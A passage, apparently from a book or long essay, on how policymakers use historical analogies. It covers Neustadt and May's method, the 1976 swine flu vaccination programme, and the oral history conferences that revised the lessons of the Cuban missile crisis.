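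Showing that experience has an effect of its own would require comparing people who held similar views before an event but experienced it differently. The police experiment comes fairly close, although students who were less inclined to see violence may have dropped out before the advanced course. The Gallipoli comparison is weaker because British and American officers also had different jobs to prepare for.

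Scholars prefer to study disasters, which weakens both Khong's finding that analogies usually mislead and Jervis's evidence. If leaders use analogies just as often before successful decisions, a list of disasters does not show that analogies caused them. In his 1988 article, Jervis acknowledged that scholars know little about whether governments on good terms perceive each other accurately. E-International Relations calls the biases that lead people to superficial lessons "far from ubiquitous". Statistical studies can help by including uneventful cases.

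May himself might have been generalising from the last war, much as he accused policymakers of doing. RealClearWorld connects his book's pessimism to the fresh memory of Vietnam.

### Jervis's later views

In 1968 Jervis had doubted that wishful thinking was as common as people supposed. He thought that when expectations and desires conflicted, expectations usually had more influence. The new edition of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 2017) has a long preface on the psychological research of the previous forty years. According to The Cove, the edition also warns decision-makers about emotions and "motivated biases", which are errors that serve a person's needs. This brings Jervis closer to the critics who say that leaders choose convenient lessons. He also thought it hard not to equate accurate perception and successful policy with rationality, a tendency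 he had already noticed in how scholars judge Churchill.

Jervis's last work on the subject, *Why postmortems fail* (2022), appeared a month after his death. He argued that political pressure and psychological bias usually lead governments to use poor methods when they investigate their own failures. For example, investigators who look only at a failure may blame a practice that was just as common when the policy worked.

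## 1986: Neustadt and May's procedure for testing an analogy

May had complained in 1973 that policymakers use history badly. He and Richard Neustadt, who had advised Truman, Kennedy and Johnson, then worked out a procedure for using it better. They taught the procedure to mid-career officials at Harvard and published it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They expected the procedure to bring only modest improvements.

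### The steps in order

Neustadt and May thought that officials under pressure start debating what to do before they understand what has changed. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, sets out the procedure for military readers and quotes its aim of slowing the "plunge toward action". The steps are roughly these:

1. **Separate what is known, unclear and presumed.** Officials list the facts that make the present situation different from the earlier one, when they felt no need to act. A presumption is something they treat as true without having established it.
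2. **List likenesses and differences.** They do this for every analogy that anyone brings up. May advised them to keep talking until they had at least three of each.
3. **Ask for the story.** Neustadt and May called this the Goldberg rule, after Avram Goldberg, a supermarket executive who asked his managers to tell him the story instead of the problem. Officials draw a timeline that goes back to the start of the issue, and ask the journalist's questions: who, what, when, where, how and why. Only then do they discuss options.
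4. **Test the presumptions.** Each person states the odds they would accept in a bet on a presumption and explains them. They also ask what new fact would make them change the plan, which Neustadt and May called Alexander's question.
5. **Place people and organisations.** Officials set the main events of a person's life, or an agency's history, beside the public events of the time, to see what may have shaped their outlook.

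The second step also applies to analogies that nobody has stated. *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's summary of the book, gives the example of President Carter's staff, who believed in 1977 that a new president can get almost anything through Congress in his first hundred days. That belief came from Franklin Roosevelt's success in 1933. But far fewer members of Congress owed their seats to Carter's narrow victory than to Roosevelt's landslide.

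The same summary illustrates the last step, placement, with two women who worked on labour policy under Roosevelt. Frances Perkins, the labor secretary, and Mary Anderson, who ran the department's Women's Bureau, did not get on, and their different class backgrounds help explain why. A colleague might have expected them to be allies because both were women. Neustadt and May admitted that placement is a kind of stereotyping, but thought a stereotype based on someone's history was better than one based on their sex.

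### The swine flu programme of 1976

Neustadt had studied one case in detail before he wrote the book. In 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked him and a physician, Harvey Fineberg, to investigate a vaccination programme that had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decisions from files and interviews.

In January 1976 many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four men, including the one who had died. Further tests raised the number of men sick with swine flu to thirteen. Blood samples suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, though *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the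 number at more than 200. State, Army and international health officials looked for other outbreaks and found none.

Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended vaccinating the whole population. President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, with the polio vaccine developers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him, and Congress provided $135 million.

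Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. Doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes death, among vaccinated people. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, early figures suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among the vaccinated. Federal officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and no swine flu pandemic occurred. Epidemiologists later counted 532 cases in vaccinated people and estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly less than one case per 100,000 doses.

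### Where the method would have helped

On 10 March Sencer met the committee of outside experts that advised the CDC on vaccines. If its members had followed the first step, their lists might have included these entries:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen recruits had fallen ill and one had died. | Would the virus spread beyond the base? | A pandemic follows whenever a virus with new surface proteins appears. |
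| The virus had passed from person to person. | How severe would the illness be? | One dose would protect each person. |
| Nobody had found an outbreak elsewhere. | Was the virus spreading unnoticed? | Manufacturers would supply the vaccine without new legislation. |

Sencer's memorandum of 13 March had separate headings for facts and assumptions, but he listed as a fact that severe epidemics or pandemics return about every ten years. That was a presumption based on very few cases. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just argued in the *New York Times* for an eleven-year cycle from only three outbreaks, in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

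Some evidence supported the 1918 analogy. The viruses were related, hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies, and both had infected young soldiers. But by 1976 doctors had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. The Fort Dix virus had also lost ground to that winter's ordinary influenza strain. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a recollection by the scientist who then directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, describes the illness as mostly mild.

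The most useful comparison was with the 1920s. Experts believed that viruses of this type had kept causing influenza, in a mild form, for about ten years after the pandemic. The resemblance in virus type, which frightened officials most, was therefore a poor guide to how many people the virus would kill.

Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme together, later wrote that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Sencer's own memorandum does not support this account. The second fact he listed in it was that the new virus was related to the one that had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919.

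Asking for the story would have raised the problem of liability. In January 1976, before anyone had identified the Fort Dix virus, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by vaccines. The Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note that said "This is not a problem." A few months later, manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, and the dispute seriously delayed the programme. A timeline of federal vaccination policy would probably have included the January proposal.

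Stating odds would have exposed a large disagreement. Most committee members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent but did not say so at the meeting. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" that swine flu would spread widely. Two days later David Mathews, Ford's health secretary, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

Neustadt and Fineberg point out that spread and severity needed separate odds. The chance of another 1918 was

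chance of a pandemic × chance that a pandemic would be as deadly as in 1918

If each was between 2 and 20 per cent, their product is between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. Low odds could still have justified acting. If a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have killed a million Americans, a 1 in 2,500 chance of it amounts to an average loss of 400 lives. Mathews also told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the probability had been only 2 or 5 per cent. He would probably have backed some kind of programme whatever probability he heard.

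Alexander's question is named after Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington. At the meeting of 10 March, he asked when the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He wanted to know what developments in the disease and in the preparations would decide it. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered.

An answer would have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. Manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest in *Reflections*, the final chapter of their report, that Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a given size.

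Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and in that time influenza could spread across a city and reach others by plane. Some sceptical state officials later claimed they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak, which might still have been too slow. Another official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

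Vaccination did not begin until October, which weakens the objection. By then more than six months had passed, including the southern hemisphere's winter, without another outbreak. The government could have reconsidered in September without losing any time. If in March it had set a trigger for vaccination, it would probably have kept the vaccine in storage, and the Guillain-Barré cases would not have occurred. Nobody needed to foresee that side effect to recognise the advantage of waiting. In 2006 Sencer and Millar still defended the programme, arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, but they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating deserved "serious question and debate".

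Placing the advisers would have shown Ford why they found 1918 so persuasive. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard terrible stories about the 1918 pandemic from his father, a doctor, and so had Cooper's deputy. When the deputy described the threat at Mathews's staff meeting, the discussion turned into family stories about the pandemic. Mathews then sent copies of a new history of it to colleagues and gave one to the president. Cooper, Kilbourne and others also saw the programme as a chance to win support for preventive medicine, a cause they had worked on for years.

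Ford did try to find out whether anyone disagreed. Before his announcement he met a group of scientists, asked for objections and offered to hear doubts in private. Nobody spoke up, although one of them later regretted keeping quiet. His staff had not invited Alexander. Most of the scientists thought Ford had already decided, so their silence was weaker evidence of agreement than he supposed. They would have found it harder to stay silent if he had asked each of them for odds, or for the evidence that would change their mind.

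### Truman's precedents for Korea

According to Garzon, *Thinking in Time* uses the Korean War to demonstrate the first two steps. For the precedents that Truman had in mind in June 1950, a short version of the lists might look like this:

| Precedent | Likeness to Korea | Difference from Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1931 | An army seized territory by force. | Japan was a great power acting for itself. North Korea was a small state that depended on Soviet support. |
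| Ethiopia, 1935 | An open invasion tested an international organisation. | Italy wanted a colony. North Korea wanted to reunite a divided country. |
| Austria, 1938 | The attacker claimed to be uniting one nation. | The Austrian army did not resist. The South Korean army did. |
| Greece, 1947 | Communists threatened a government that the United States supported. | The Greek government was fighting guerrillas and did not need American combat troops. |

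Japan, Italy and Germany went on to attack other countries, but North Korea was too weak to do that. Because of this difference, the precedents of the 1930s mattered only if, as Truman presumed, Stalin was behind the invasion and would try something similar elsewhere. Soviet documents that became available in the 1990s show that Stalin had approved the attack, but they do not show that he planned a series of others.

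The lists also help define an objective. Neustadt and May observed that if the earlier situation was tolerable, one possible aim is to restore it. In Korea that meant driving the invaders back across the 38th parallel. The precedents of the 1930s supported this aim but gave no reason to conquer North Korea.

But a written objective probably would not have held. On 29 June 1950 Acheson said publicly that the United States was fighting only to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion. After MacArthur's successful landing at Inchon in September, Truman let him advance into the north. The government had stated the right objective but abandoned it when a more ambitious one seemed within reach. Alexander's question would have been more useful at that point, because officials could have used it to decide beforehand what signs of Chinese preparations would make them halt.

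### How good is the evidence for the method?

The main success story in *Thinking in Time* is the Cuban missile crisis, in which ExComm supposedly used few analogies and examined them carefully. Neustadt and May wrote before Bundy disclosed the secret trade and the Kennedy Library released most of the recordings, which show a less careful discussion. Later admirers of the book disagree about the Pearl Harbor parallel. Garzon says ExComm dismissed it, but Donato says it persuaded Kennedy not to launch a sudden air strike. If accepting the analogy and rejecting it both count as good use of history, the case provides little evidence about the method.

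ExComm also had no such method to follow in 1962, so its success would show at best that careful discussion helps, not that making lists leads to it.

The swine flu case is no better as a test. Neustadt took one of the steps from that meeting, so we would expect it to fit the meeting's main failure. He and Fineberg also knew which presumptions had turned out to be wrong. They list six problems that nobody mentioned to Ford, including side effects, children's doses and liability, and believe that signs of each were visible at the time. But most of Ford's aides told them that some of these problems could not have been foreseen. An official in March 1976 would have had to check dozens of presumptions, most of which would have caused no trouble.

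Margaret Wyszomirski, whose 1987 review Garzon summarises, criticised the book for not comparing its cases systematically. A proper comparison would include decisions that went badly even though officials had examined their analogies, and decisions that went well even though they hadn't. Neustadt and May surveyed former students, who said they found placing organisations the most useful step. This shows that the course taught them something new, but not that their decisions improved.

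Another difficulty is that the procedure takes time. In the summer of 1979 American intelligence reported a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and senators threatened to hold up an arms control treaty because of it. By late September analysts had concluded from old records that the brigade had almost certainly been there since 1962. Neustadt and May used the episode to show the value of a timeline, but the search took weeks, and politicians had committed themselves before it was finished. The shorter steps are more realistic in a crisis. A group can take a few minutes to ask what would change its mind, though it may need much longer to agree on an answer.

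Officials can also use the lists to defend a choice they have already made. Sencer's memorandum set out facts, assumptions and four options with arguments for and against, but Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that he wrote three of the options so that readers would reject them. McGeorge Bundy's 1965 list of differences between the French and American wars in Vietnam had likewise defended a policy he already supported. May's rule of three likenesses and three differences would not have stopped either man, because it sets a minimum number but does not require officials to identify which ones matter to the decision.

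Neustadt and Fineberg suggested some safeguards against this. They wanted scientists from outside the influenza field to check the experts' reasoning, and a panel of experienced administrators to look for practical problems. They also wanted officials to publish their assumptions before a decision so that others could revisit them. They expected resistance to stating odds, since Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused to give Ford a number. If no one would state odds, they recommended asking Alexander's question as the next best option.

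### Applied history after 1986

The Harvard course, Uses of History, was still taught after its founders died, and the method spread slowly beyond it. NASA's history office put an outline of the steps on its website, and the US Army's chief of staff included the book on his 2012 professional reading list, but neither shows that anyone used the steps to make a decision.

Graham Allison, who had recruited May to Harvard's school of government in the 1970s, later wrote a manifesto with the historian Niall Ferguson. As Harvard Kennedy School's *Teaching Time* describes, they proposed a Council of Historical Advisors to work alongside the president's economic and national security advisers. They called the field applied history and defined it as the attempt to clarify present choices by analysing precedents and analogues. Such a council could produce timelines and alternative precedents faster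 than an ordinary staff, but a president would choose its members and could choose historians who agreed with him.

Allison's best-known project compares many past cases instead of relying on one. He and his researchers studied 16 rivalries in which a rising power challenged an established one, and found that 12 ended in war. He then asked whether the United States and China could avoid the same outcome. A set of cases is less likely to mislead than a single vivid one, but the likenesses and differences between past and present still matter. Both rivalries on his list that began after 1945 ended without a war between the rivals. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, in which case 12 out of 16 is too high a starting estimate of the risk of war today. Two cases are too few to be sure, and the total also depends on which rivalries the researchers chose to include.

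Donato, a US Army Reserve captain and historian, proposed in 2024 that the armed forces build the steps into their official planning procedures. He notes that the steps resemble parts of the Army's decision-making process and some techniques that intelligence analysts already use. He thinks a list of differences between Iraq and Afghanistan might have shown in 2009 why tactics that had worked in one country could fail in the other, but this is another judgment made in hindsight. His example from Ukraine is more useful because it concerns the future. He suggested that if Ukraine could not greatly increase its arms production within months, its supporters might need to reconsider when to negotiate.

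The evidence for the method is still mainly examples of this kind and the opinions of people who teach it. A planning staff could test it by recording its odds and its answers to Alexander's question before each decision, then checking how often the forecasts were right and whether anyone changed course when the named evidence appeared. The staff would also need forecasts from similar teams that had not used the procedure to learn whether it made a difference.

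## 1987 to 2002: Participants in the missile crisis revise its lessons

In *Thinking in Time*, Neustadt and May treated the Cuban missile crisis as a model of careful judgment. In March 1987, a year after the book came out, surviving members of ExComm met scholars at Hawk's Cay, a resort in the Florida Keys, to review their decisions using newly released documents. The meeting was the first of six conferences on the crisis. Soviet and Cuban officials joined the later ones, and the Americans learned that they had misjudged both the forces in Cuba and the danger of attacking them.

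### How critical oral history works

James Blight, a psychologist at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, wanted to know how frightened the decision-makers were in 1962 and how fear affected their thinking. Official papers rarely record feelings, and memories change over 25 years. With Janet Lang, David Welch and other colleagues, he developed critical oral history, in which former decision-makers and scholars discuss events together, using declassified documents. The Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada describes Blight and Lang as the main organisers of more than two dozen such conferences.

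According to the University of New Hampshire's *UNH Magazine*, participants argue at the table, over lunch and late into the night, and some have shouted or walked out. Nobody reads out a prepared paper. The writer Frances FitzGerald called the method a "cross between oral history and group therapy". The documents make it harder for a former minister to win an argument by appealing to secrets only he knows. The History and Public Policy Program's *Critical Oral History Conference Series*, which continues the method, describes them as a level playing field for former opponents and scholars.

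Hindsight makes it hard for former officials to find their mistakes. They know that the crisis ended without a war, and people who know how something ended tend to remember having expected it. An official needs records from October 1962, such as a memorandum, to check what he actually expected, and papers and witnesses from the other side to learn what he did not know. McNamara could not have learned from his own files that the CIA had counted only about a quarter of the Soviet troops in Cuba.

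### Hawk's Cay and Cambridge, 1987

At Hawk's Cay, McGeorge Bundy read aloud a letter from Dean Rusk about the evening of 27 October 1962. Rusk wrote that President Kennedy had told him to prepare a fallback in case the secret approach to Khrushchev failed. Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, would ask the UN secretary-general, U Thant, to propose publicly that both sides remove their missiles from Turkey and Cuba. Kennedy could then accept a UN proposal instead of a Soviet demand. Khrushchev backed down the next morning, so Cordier never had to act.

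If Rusk was right, Kennedy was preparing to make the trade in public rather than go to war. But only Rusk and Kennedy had known of the plan, and Rusk described it 25 years later. Ernest May and Philip Zelikow, who edited the ExComm recordings, have questioned his account.

The advisers also found that they had judged the danger very differently. Welch told UNH Magazine that the group learned how frightened some members of the administration had been and how calm others were. McNamara remembered leaving the White House on 27 October and wondering whether he would live to see another Saturday. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, had sat in the same meetings but thought American nuclear superiority made a Soviet attack very unlikely.

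Three Soviet participants came to the second conference, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that October. They could speak more freely because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to fill in the "blank spots" in Soviet history. Garthoff notes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that for nearly two decades before 1985, Soviet accounts of the crisis left out Khrushchev's name.

The visitors disagreed about why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. Sergo Mikoyan, the son of Anastas Mikoyan, said Khrushchev had wanted to protect Cuba, while Fyodor Burlatsky, a former speechwriter for Khrushchev, stressed the nuclear balance. Neither had helped make the decision, so the Americans needed to hear from more senior officials to settle the question.

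### Moscow and Antigua, 1989 and 1991

Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister in 1962, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador in Washington, attended the Moscow conference in January 1989. To the Americans' surprise, the Soviet hosts had also invited a Cuban delegation. Sorensen admitted at this conference that he had edited *Thirteen Days*.

The National Security Archive had just obtained the first files on Operation Mongoose, the secret American campaign against Castro after the Bay of Pigs. One paper from July 1962 listed the option of using a provocation to overthrow him by military force. McNamara told the conference that if he had been a Cuban leader, he thought he "might have expected a U.S. invasion". He still denied that Kennedy had decided to invade, but now accepted that the Cubans had good reason to think so.

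The Cubans also said that more than 40,000 Soviet troops had been on the island. The US government had estimated about 10,000 during the crisis. A 1992 letter in The New York Review of Books, responding to a report of a later conference, put the number at 43,000. Invading American troops would have met about four times as many Soviet soldiers as expected, and killing large numbers of them would have made it harder for Khrushchev to avoid retaliating.

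The Antigua conference in January 1991 gave the Cubans more time to explain their part in the crisis. The letters that Castro and Khrushchev exchanged during the crisis had become public in late 1990. In his letter of 26 October 1962, Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. He had pressed for a much more dangerous course than Kennedy or Khrushchev, yet most American accounts had treated the crisis as a contest between Washington and Moscow.

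### Havana, 1992: tactical nuclear weapons

Castro was due to speak only at the opening and closing of the Havana conference in January 1992, but he stayed for all four days. According to George Washington University, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, told the conference that the Soviet Union had sent nine tactical nuclear missiles to Cuba for use against an invasion, and that commanders there could have fired them without further orders. McNamara interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly.

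On 26 October 1962 John McCone showed Kennedy a photograph of a launcher in Cuba that could fire tactical nuclear weapons, but American officials did not know that the warheads were there.

Mark Kramer, a scholar of the Soviet military at Brown University, challenged Gribkov's account in The New York Review of Books that May. He pointed out that Gribkov had produced no documents, and he doubted that Khrushchev, who had rejected Castro's plea for a nuclear strike, would have let a general in Cuba start a nuclear war. Kramer listened to the Russian recordings of the conference and found that Gribkov had been more cautious than the Americans had reported. Gribkov had said that the warheads had not been released for use and were 250 to 300 kilometres from where the troops would need them.

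Arthur Schlesinger, who had reported Gribkov's claim, replied with a document that Blight's colleague Bruce Allyn had since found in Moscow. In this later assessment of the operation, the Soviet General Staff wrote that the commander in Cuba could decide to use tactical nuclear weapons "as an exception" if he could not get orders from Moscow. That was an important condition, but an invasion might well have met it, because Soviet planners expected the Americans to sink the ship that carried Soviet communications. Kramer continued the argument with Blight, Allyn and Welch in 1993, in an exchange listed in Hershberg (1993), *CWIHP Bulletin No. 3 (Fall 1993)*.

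Soviet records collected by the National Security Archive, including a report written in December 1962, later supported Gribkov's account of the weapons. There were about 100 tactical warheads, far more than Gribkov had mentioned, and most were for coastal cruise missiles.

On the commander's authority, Kramer has the better case. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, reconstructed the orders to General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet troops in Cuba:

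- **8 September 1962:** The defence ministry drafts an order that would let Pliev use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defence. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, does not sign it.
- **22 and 25 October:** Malinovsky sends cables that forbid any use of nuclear weapons without explicit permission from Moscow.
- **26 October:** Pliev asks Moscow to approve moving warheads closer to the missiles and to let him prepare tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refuses.

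The unsigned draft may explain Allyn's document, since the General Staff could have described the authority it had planned to give Pliev as though he had received it.

Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the brink*, returned to the dispute using military records that the Russian defence ministry declassified in May 2022. The Wilson Center has published translations of more than 30 of these records. Radchenko and Zubok write that Pliev's troops had no authority to fire missiles at the United States on their own, and that it is "doubtful" they could use tactical weapons (quoted in Haas, 2023, *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Soviet leaders discussed the question in the Kremlin on the night of 22 October and ordered Pliev to wait for instructions.

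Moscow repeatedly forbade Pliev to use the weapons, which leaves some doubt about whether he had permission to use them in the weeks before 22 October. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Radchenko suggests that Soviet leaders repeated the order to be safe, because their armed forces had never attempted such an operation and had no settled procedures for it. He concludes that Pliev "probably" had no such authority.

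But the danger did not depend only on formal authority. Kramer notes that the warheads had no technical locks, though Pliev would have needed the cooperation of officers all along the chain of command to use one without permission. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 although its rules allowed it to fire only at attacking aircraft. Officers under bombardment and out of contact with Moscow might also have broken the rule against using nuclear weapons without permission.

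### Havana, 2002: the submarines

The last conference took place in October 2002, while the American government was considering an invasion of Iraq. On 7 October President Bush had quoted Kennedy in a speech about the threat from Saddam Hussein. The conference's organisers, Blight and Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, drew a different lesson. According to Arms Control Today, they called 27 October 1962 "the most dangerous day in recorded history" and recommended reflecting on it before deciding what to do about Iraq.

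The main new evidence concerned four Soviet submarines that the US Navy had hunted near Cuba. Unknown to the Americans, each carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. During the crisis McNamara had assured Kennedy that the Navy would use only small practice charges to signal to the submarines. John Peterson, a retired captain who had served on one of the destroyers, said that sailors packed grenades into toilet-paper tubes so that the grenades would sink deep before exploding. Vadim Orlov, who had been aboard the submarine B-59, compared the noise to sitting in an oil drum while someone struck it with a sledgehammer.

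Orlov said that on 27 October the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered his crew to arm the nuclear torpedo. The boat was extremely hot and had lost contact with Moscow. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed Savitsky down. Newspapers later described Arkhipov as the man who saved the world.

Radchenko is sceptical because the story rests on contradictory recollections. In some accounts, Savitsky twice came close to firing. In *Nuclear Folly*, the historian Serhii Plokhy places the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when a low-flying American aircraft dropped flares to take photographs and Savitsky mistook them for an attack. Radchenko agrees with a colleague that the chance of Savitsky starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". There is much stronger evidence that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes than that one of them nearly fired.

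### McNamara and the part played by luck

Writers often quote McNamara as saying after the crisis that there was no longer any such thing as strategy, only crisis management. By the last conference, he believed almost the opposite. "It was luck that prevented nuclear war," he said in *The Fog of War*, a documentary about his career.

This change began before the conferences. By 1986 McNamara was telling Blight that governments should try to prevent crises instead of trusting themselves to manage them, and he wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. He also had painful experience in Vietnam of a policy he could not control. He therefore had reason to welcome evidence that the missile crisis had been more dangerous than he knew, much as Jervis would expect. But he did not interpret every fact to suit himself. At the Moscow conference he made an awkward concession about American policy towards Cuba,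 and Gribkov's testimony showed that an invasion McNamara had helped prepare could have led to nuclear war.

Bundy attended the same early meetings and drew a milder conclusion. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), he put the chance of nuclear war at perhaps 1 in 100, which he still considered too high. He wrote before Gribkov spoke, but his estimate is also compatible with McNamara's claim, because a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war is a terrible risk even though peace is the most likely result.

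The danger from an American attack on Cuba depended on several things at once:

chance of nuclear war = chance of an invasion × chance that Soviet troops would use nuclear weapons × chance that the war would spread

Gribkov's evidence makes it seem more likely that Soviet forces would have used nuclear weapons against an American invasion of Cuba, though Pliev's orders make it seem less likely again. Rusk's letter, if accurate, makes the invasion itself seem less likely, because it suggests that Kennedy would have publicly given up the Jupiter missiles before he invaded. The recordings from 27 October also support this view.

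Historians still disagree about how great the risk of nuclear war was. According to The American Scholar, the lawyer Theodore Voorhees argues that there was never much danger, while Plokhy takes the opposite view. McNamara was right that Kennedy and Khrushchev depended on luck, since neither could have stopped a submarine captain who panicked. But luck alone does not explain the outcome, because both men also reduced that dependence. Khrushchev sent Pliev his orders before the blockade began, and Kennedy did not retaliate when the U-2 was shot down.

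### Different lessons in Moscow and Havana

Soviet leaders had concluded long before the conferences that they needed tighter control over their weapons and allies. According to the National Security Archive, they first planned to leave the tactical weapons in Cuba because the agreement with Kennedy did not cover them. Anastas Mikoyan spent most of November 1962 negotiating with Castro and came to think that leaving the weapons there was too risky. On 22 November he told Castro that a Soviet law forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons to another country. No such law existed, and he then cabled Moscow to suggest passing one.

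Kramer traces the same concern in eastern Europe. Romania and other Soviet allies asked in 1965 and 1966 for a say in the use of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. Later in the decade, it began fitting electronic locks to its missiles. Kramer thinks Soviet leaders might have shared some control if Castro and Pliev had not alarmed them. His conclusion is tentative because the most important papers remain in Moscow and Soviet leaders already preferred central control.

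Castro drew a lesson about relying on a powerful ally. Before the second day of the 1992 Havana conference, he stayed up reading the letters in which Kennedy and Khrushchev had settled Cuba's future without him. He thought Khrushchev should have announced the missiles openly, as a lawful agreement between two states, because secrecy made them look like a crime. A Cuban official later proposed a toast to the mystery of whether Cuba had suffered more from American aggression or Soviet friendship. Fear had not made Castro more restrained, as it may have made Khrushchev. He told the conference that he would have agreed to use the tactical weapons against an invasion, although he expected Cuba to disappear in the war that followed.

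These differences fit Jervis's point that each participant sees only part of an event. McNamara had worried about losing control of a crisis, Mikoyan had dealt with a furious ally, and Castro had expected an invasion.

### How far to trust the participants

A quarrel at a 1989 conference in Moscow shows how badly memory can fail. On 26 October 1962 John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, the local head of the KGB. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had offered to remove the missiles under UN supervision if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. American officials took this for a message from the Kremlin. At the conference, Feklisov said that Scali had proposed the idea, and Scali angrily denied it.

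Fursenko and Naftali later checked the KGB's files and found no sign that Moscow had ordered the offer. In Feklisov's cable from that day, a worried Scali wonders aloud whether Castro might give up the missiles in return for a promise. Feklisov later contradicted his cable in his memoirs, where he wrote that they had not discussed any solution at that lunch. The cable may not be fully reliable either, because a KGB officer who had made an unauthorised offer would have had good reason to attribute it to someone else.

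Gribkov was also an uneven witness, right about the tactical weapons but probably wrong about Pliev's authority. In early 1994 Gribkov said that Pliev had ordered warheads out of storage without permission, but was no longer certain when Kramer questioned him that September. The officer in charge of the warheads, Nikolai Beloborodov, told Kramer that none had left storage during the crisis. The journalist Michael Dobbs has since found evidence that Soviet troops moved nuclear cruise missiles close to the American base at Guantánamo on the night of 26 October, so Beloborodov's memory is open to question too.

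Participants may want to excuse their decisions, and everyone involved has some reason to prefer a dramatic story. Morgan (2023) finds that recent histories tend to present the crisis as a near catastrophe averted by luck. Radchenko thinks that historians exaggerate the danger partly to attract readers and partly because warning people seems responsible. Exaggerating the danger might do little harm if it made leaders more careful, but he adds that the memory of the crisis is useful only if it does not paralyse them.

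Without the conferences, though, much of this evidence would have stayed hidden. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the recordings of their meetings destroyed, and only 31 pages of notes survive from the time of the missile crisis. Rusk's plan left no known record. Other testimony led to documents officials had kept secret. After researchers gave Castro more than 10,000 pages of American records in 1992, he released some of his own, and Gribkov's claim prompted scholars to look for the Soviet orders.

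### Hanoi, 1997

Blight and his colleagues used the method in Hanoi in June 1997, when McNamara and other Americans met their former enemies from the Vietnam War. Lang told UNH Magazine that McNamara had let the organisers use him as "bait" and that the project would not have happened without him.

The meeting cast doubt on how American officials had interpreted one of the attacks that led to the bombing of North Vietnam. In February 1965 Bundy and others had taken the attack on the American base at Pleiku as a deliberate challenge from Hanoi, partly because Bundy was in South Vietnam that day. Dang Vu Hiep, a Vietnamese general, said that local commanders had planned the attack without orders from Hanoi and had not known about Bundy's visit. Even if the Americans had misread the attack, Johnson's advisers had been discussing a bombing campaign for months, and another attack would probably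 have prompted it.

McNamara also argued that both governments had missed chances to end the war early. Most of the Vietnamese disagreed. They said the bombing had convinced them that American peace offers were insincere, and they refused to share the blame equally. The scholars had far fewer Vietnamese documents than American ones, so they could not check these answers as they had checked Gribkov's.

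The most direct challenge to the thinking of 1965 had come two years before the conference, when McNamara visited Hanoi to prepare for it. Nguyen Co Thach, a former foreign minister, told him that the Vietnamese had fought the Chinese for a thousand years and had never been their pawns. If he was right, officials who compared Vietnam with Korea had failed at the first of Khong's diagnostic tasks, defining the situation. However, Thach's government had accepted Chinese weapons and troops in the 1960s, and he had reason to stress the old hostility after Vietnam and China fought a border war in 1979.

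## 1981 to 2026: Experiments and statistics on learning from experience

Former officials could tell the conference organisers what they had believed in 1962 or 1965, but their testimony could not show whether a crisis would have gone differently with advisers who remembered a different war. In an experiment, researchers can give one group a historical comparison, withhold it from another, and see whether the groups decide differently. Statistical studies cover many leaders or countries at once, including uneventful cases.

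### Matching a new crisis with an old war

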